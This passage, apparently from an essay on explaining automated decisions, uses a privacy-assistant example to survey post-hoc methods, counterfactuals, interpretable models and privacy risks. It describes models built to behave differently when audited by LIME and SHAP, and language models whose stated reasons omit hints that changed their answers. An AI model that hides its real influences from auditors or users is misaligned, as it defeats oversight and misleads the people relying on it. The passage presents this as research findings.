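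For the weather assistant, anyone with the five numbers can check an explanation. With an opaque model, the supplier has to rely on post-hoc methods, which can give different explanations of the same result.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) applied four such methods to one prediction about one person. The model was a gradient-boosted tree, which combines many small decision trees, and it used 12 facts about each person from a standard income dataset. One version of SHAP attributed a large part of the result to the first fact in the list, while another method, DiCE, gave most weight to the ninth.

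None of the methods had malfunctioned. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a result, and that there is no unique mathematical way to divide the result among its inputs. LIME examines how the model behaves on cases close to the person's, while SHAP compares the person's case with others. Both approaches are defensible, so a supplier can choose whichever gives the most convenient answer. The supplier can also adjust the method's settings, the comparison group and the details of the model.

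How much this matters depends on what the explanation's provider wants. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations, such as engineers looking for errors in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank has good reason to prefer an explanation that nobody can contest.

A privacy assistant is usually closer to the cooperative end, because its supplier loses little if the user rejects a piece of advice. Bordt and colleagues think that explanations can build trust if the provider deals with people over a long period and they can test what it tells them. An assistant that someone uses every week gives them regular explanations, so it fits these conditions much better than a single loan refusal does. This reasoning no longer holds if app makers pay the supplier, because the supplier then has something to hide from the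 user.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that developers can deliberately make both methods' explanations misleading. Both methods test a model on altered copies of real cases, and many of these copies look unlike any real person. The researchers built classifiers that could recognise the copies. These classifiers discriminated by race or sex when assessing real people but used harmless factors for the copies, so the explanations mostly reported the harmless factors. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by some of the same researchers, showed that developers can also train models whose counterfactuals look fair but change drastically after a tiny alteration to the person's data.

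A dishonest supplier could use the same trick to hide the effect of app makers' payments on its assistant's advice. The assistant would take the payments into account for real requests but ignore them when explanation software tested it. An auditor with a log of real requests might notice that the stated reasons predicted the advice badly, but a user who sees only her own requests would have little chance of noticing.

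*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues more broadly that post-hoc explanations are inevitably unstable because they approximate a complex model with a simpler one, and that they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the result. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but it is too broad. A program finds a counterfactual by running the actual model on changed inputs, so the different result comes from that model rather than an approximation of it. The supplier can still choose an unhelpful counterfactual.

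### Reasons that language models give for their answers

According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's draft guidance states that asking a language model to explain itself does not produce a valid explanation under the GDPR, because the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. In the draft's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation supports the answer but does not describe how the model produced it. The same problem arises when an assistant built on a language model writes its advice and its reason together, because the reason looks like a report of how the model reached the advice.

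Experiments largely support the authority's view. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

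*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) used ordinary questions without planted hints and found much lower rates of unfaithfulness. The researchers asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. The researchers counted systematic contradictions of this kind as rationalisation, and found them in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

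The same Claude model did badly in one study and very well in the other, but the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues looked only at cases in which they knew an influence had changed the answer, while a model can avoid contradicting itself and still omit what influenced it. The hint experiment is the better guide for a privacy assistant because app developers write the descriptions the assistant reads, and a line such as "trusted by ten million families" could sway its advice without appearing in the reason it gives. Newer models have since replaced the ones both studies tested, so the exact percentages may not apply to a current assistant.

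A supplier can run a similar test on its own product. In cases where advertising was the stated reason for the advice, the supplier could change only the purpose of the request, from advertising to navigation, and check whether the advice changes. It could also add flattering phrases to an app's description and count how often they change the advice without appearing in the explanation.

The square-root example also shows why a stated reason can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 3 by 3, without knowing how the model found it. Similarly, "a weather app works just as well if you type in your city" is a good reason for the woman to refuse, whether or not it influenced the model. Since she makes the decision, she may care more about good arguments than about how the software works.

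That defence works only for advice. If the assistant refuses requests automatically and Article 22 applies, she is entitled to know what the system actually did. Even for advice, a heading such as "Reasons to refuse" would be more accurate than "Why we recommended this". Alternatively, the supplier could let fixed rules make the decision, as ARIEL does, and use the language model only to word the result. The supplier could then compare the text with the calculation before the user sees it.

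### Four answers to the tension

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid post-hoc explanations altogether and use models that people can follow directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income.

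Her answer works well for the weather app. The supplier could replace the logistic regression with the longer advertising rule, and the explanation would then have perfect fidelity. The advice would change in only one of the 16 combinations, where the old model put the probability of "deny" at 0.55. If that probability is right, the new rule would correctly predict the user's choice 45% of the time in this case instead of 55%. If all 16 combinations are equally common, average accuracy would fall by about 0.6 percentage points.

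The Dutch draft takes a similar position. PPC Land reports that it counts small regression models and small decision trees as "insightful" models. Its example is a formula for Groningen house prices that starts at €100,000 and adds €5,000 per square metre. Bordt and colleagues also favour interpretable models where society is unwilling to leave any discretion to the company using the system.

The main objection is that people may still not understand a transparent model. The logistic regression is transparent, but the CJEU would not accept its formula as an explanation. Löbner and colleagues kept a tree that was too large to display because pruning it made the predictions worse. A system that classifies photos has no short list of meaningful facts on which to base an explanation. A transparent model makes a faithful explanation possible, but somebody still has to decide what the explanation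 should include.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They argued that a person who wants to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time needs to know what would have changed the result, not how the model works inside. For the woman, one short and exactly true sentence about advertising is enough to explain this. Loredan thinks data-protection law may come to favour explanations of this kind, and cites research by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority for the EU's own institutions, which found that users tend to prefer them.

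But a counterfactual is a poor basis for arguing that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and changes her circumstances, from contesting the decision as a mistake. They prove that if a counterfactual conflicts with her sound intuition, this shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, so her own result could still be correct.

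They identify stronger grounds for reversing a decision. The system may have used false information about the person, or ignored evidence that would have changed the result. Equally good models may also disagree about her. Suppose the supplier trains ten versions of its assistant that perform equally well, and seven recommend refusal while three recommend acceptance. If the supplier has no good reason to prefer the version it chose and its data about her are correct, the chance that a randomly chosen version gives her the wrong advice is at least:

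minimum of (7/10, 3/10) = 30%

An explanation could describe one of those versions with perfect fidelity and give her no hint that three others disagreed.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to run the model on alternative inputs. The weather assistant could show four switches, one for each factor, and let the woman see how the advice changes. This would be faithful to the model and require no technical vocabulary, but it would take more effort than most people will spend on a permission request. App developers could also use the switches to learn which purposes to disguise.

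The third answer is to put a short text on top of a full one. Loredan describes a proposal by the European Parliament's research service for bullet points that link to more detailed descriptions. Layers can serve both hurried and curious users, and a journalist or consumer group can read the full text on everyone's behalf. But most people will read only the top layer, so layering doesn't remove the need to choose. Each layer has to be true on its own, because a correct statement behind a link does not repair a false one in the top layer.

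The computer scientist Tim Miller would choose by looking at how people explain things to each other. His review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that people rarely want all the causes of an event. They usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes that fit what they already know. If the woman accepted a location request from a map app last week, she is probably asking why the assistant treats the weather app differently. "This app would use your location for advertising" answers her question, unless the map app would do the same.

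People also choose which causes to mention in order to excuse themselves or persuade others, so imitating their explanations does not guarantee honesty. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* uses Miller's work to argue that explanations help people hold each other to account in conversation, and that an approximation of a model's behaviour cannot do this. A box on a phone screen is a poor substitute for a conversation, but Miller's findings can still help a supplier choose among statements it already knows to be true.

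The four proposals are compatible, and the best design for a small assistant probably combines them. The supplier can use a simple rule as its model, pick the true counterfactual that answers the user's likely question, and link to the rule. Choosing an explanation is harder for an opaque model, because the supplier may not know which statements are true. It should test its explanations on real requests and accept that it may have to replace the model.

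### Explanations that reveal other people's data

A faithful explanation can also disclose too much. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a website that tells a user it recommended a product because her friends clicked on it. The explanation may be accurate and easy to understand, but the friends may not want anyone to know what they looked at.

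A privacy assistant that learns from similar users has the same problem, and exact numbers make it worse. Suppose it tells the woman on Monday that 11 of 20 similar users refused a request. On Tuesday her sister joins the group and answers the same request, and the figure becomes 12 of 21. If the woman knows that nothing else has changed, she can infer that her sister refused. "Just over half of similar users refused" would have been true on both days, so it would not have revealed the sister's answer.

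Counterfactuals can carry a similar risk. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a controller would raise privacy concerns by showing someone the record of the most similar real person who got a different result. An invented case avoids disclosing anyone's record directly, but Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* that an attacker can sometimes use the distance between a person's data and the counterfactual to infer whether the model was trained on that person's data.

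An explanation can also reveal private information about the user. "You refused similar requests from dating apps" is harmless if only the user sees it, but she may share the phone with her partner. Keeping all data on the device does not prevent this, so details about past choices are safer behind the "Why?" link than in a notification.

The CJEU noted in *Dun & Bradstreet* that, wherever possible, a controller should communicate personal data in a way that does not infringe other people's rights. This favours rounding or grouping the figures over withholding the explanation. The supplier can replace "12 of 21" with "just over half", which loses a little detail. But it cannot protect the sister by telling the woman that the advice came only from her own past choices, because that would be false.
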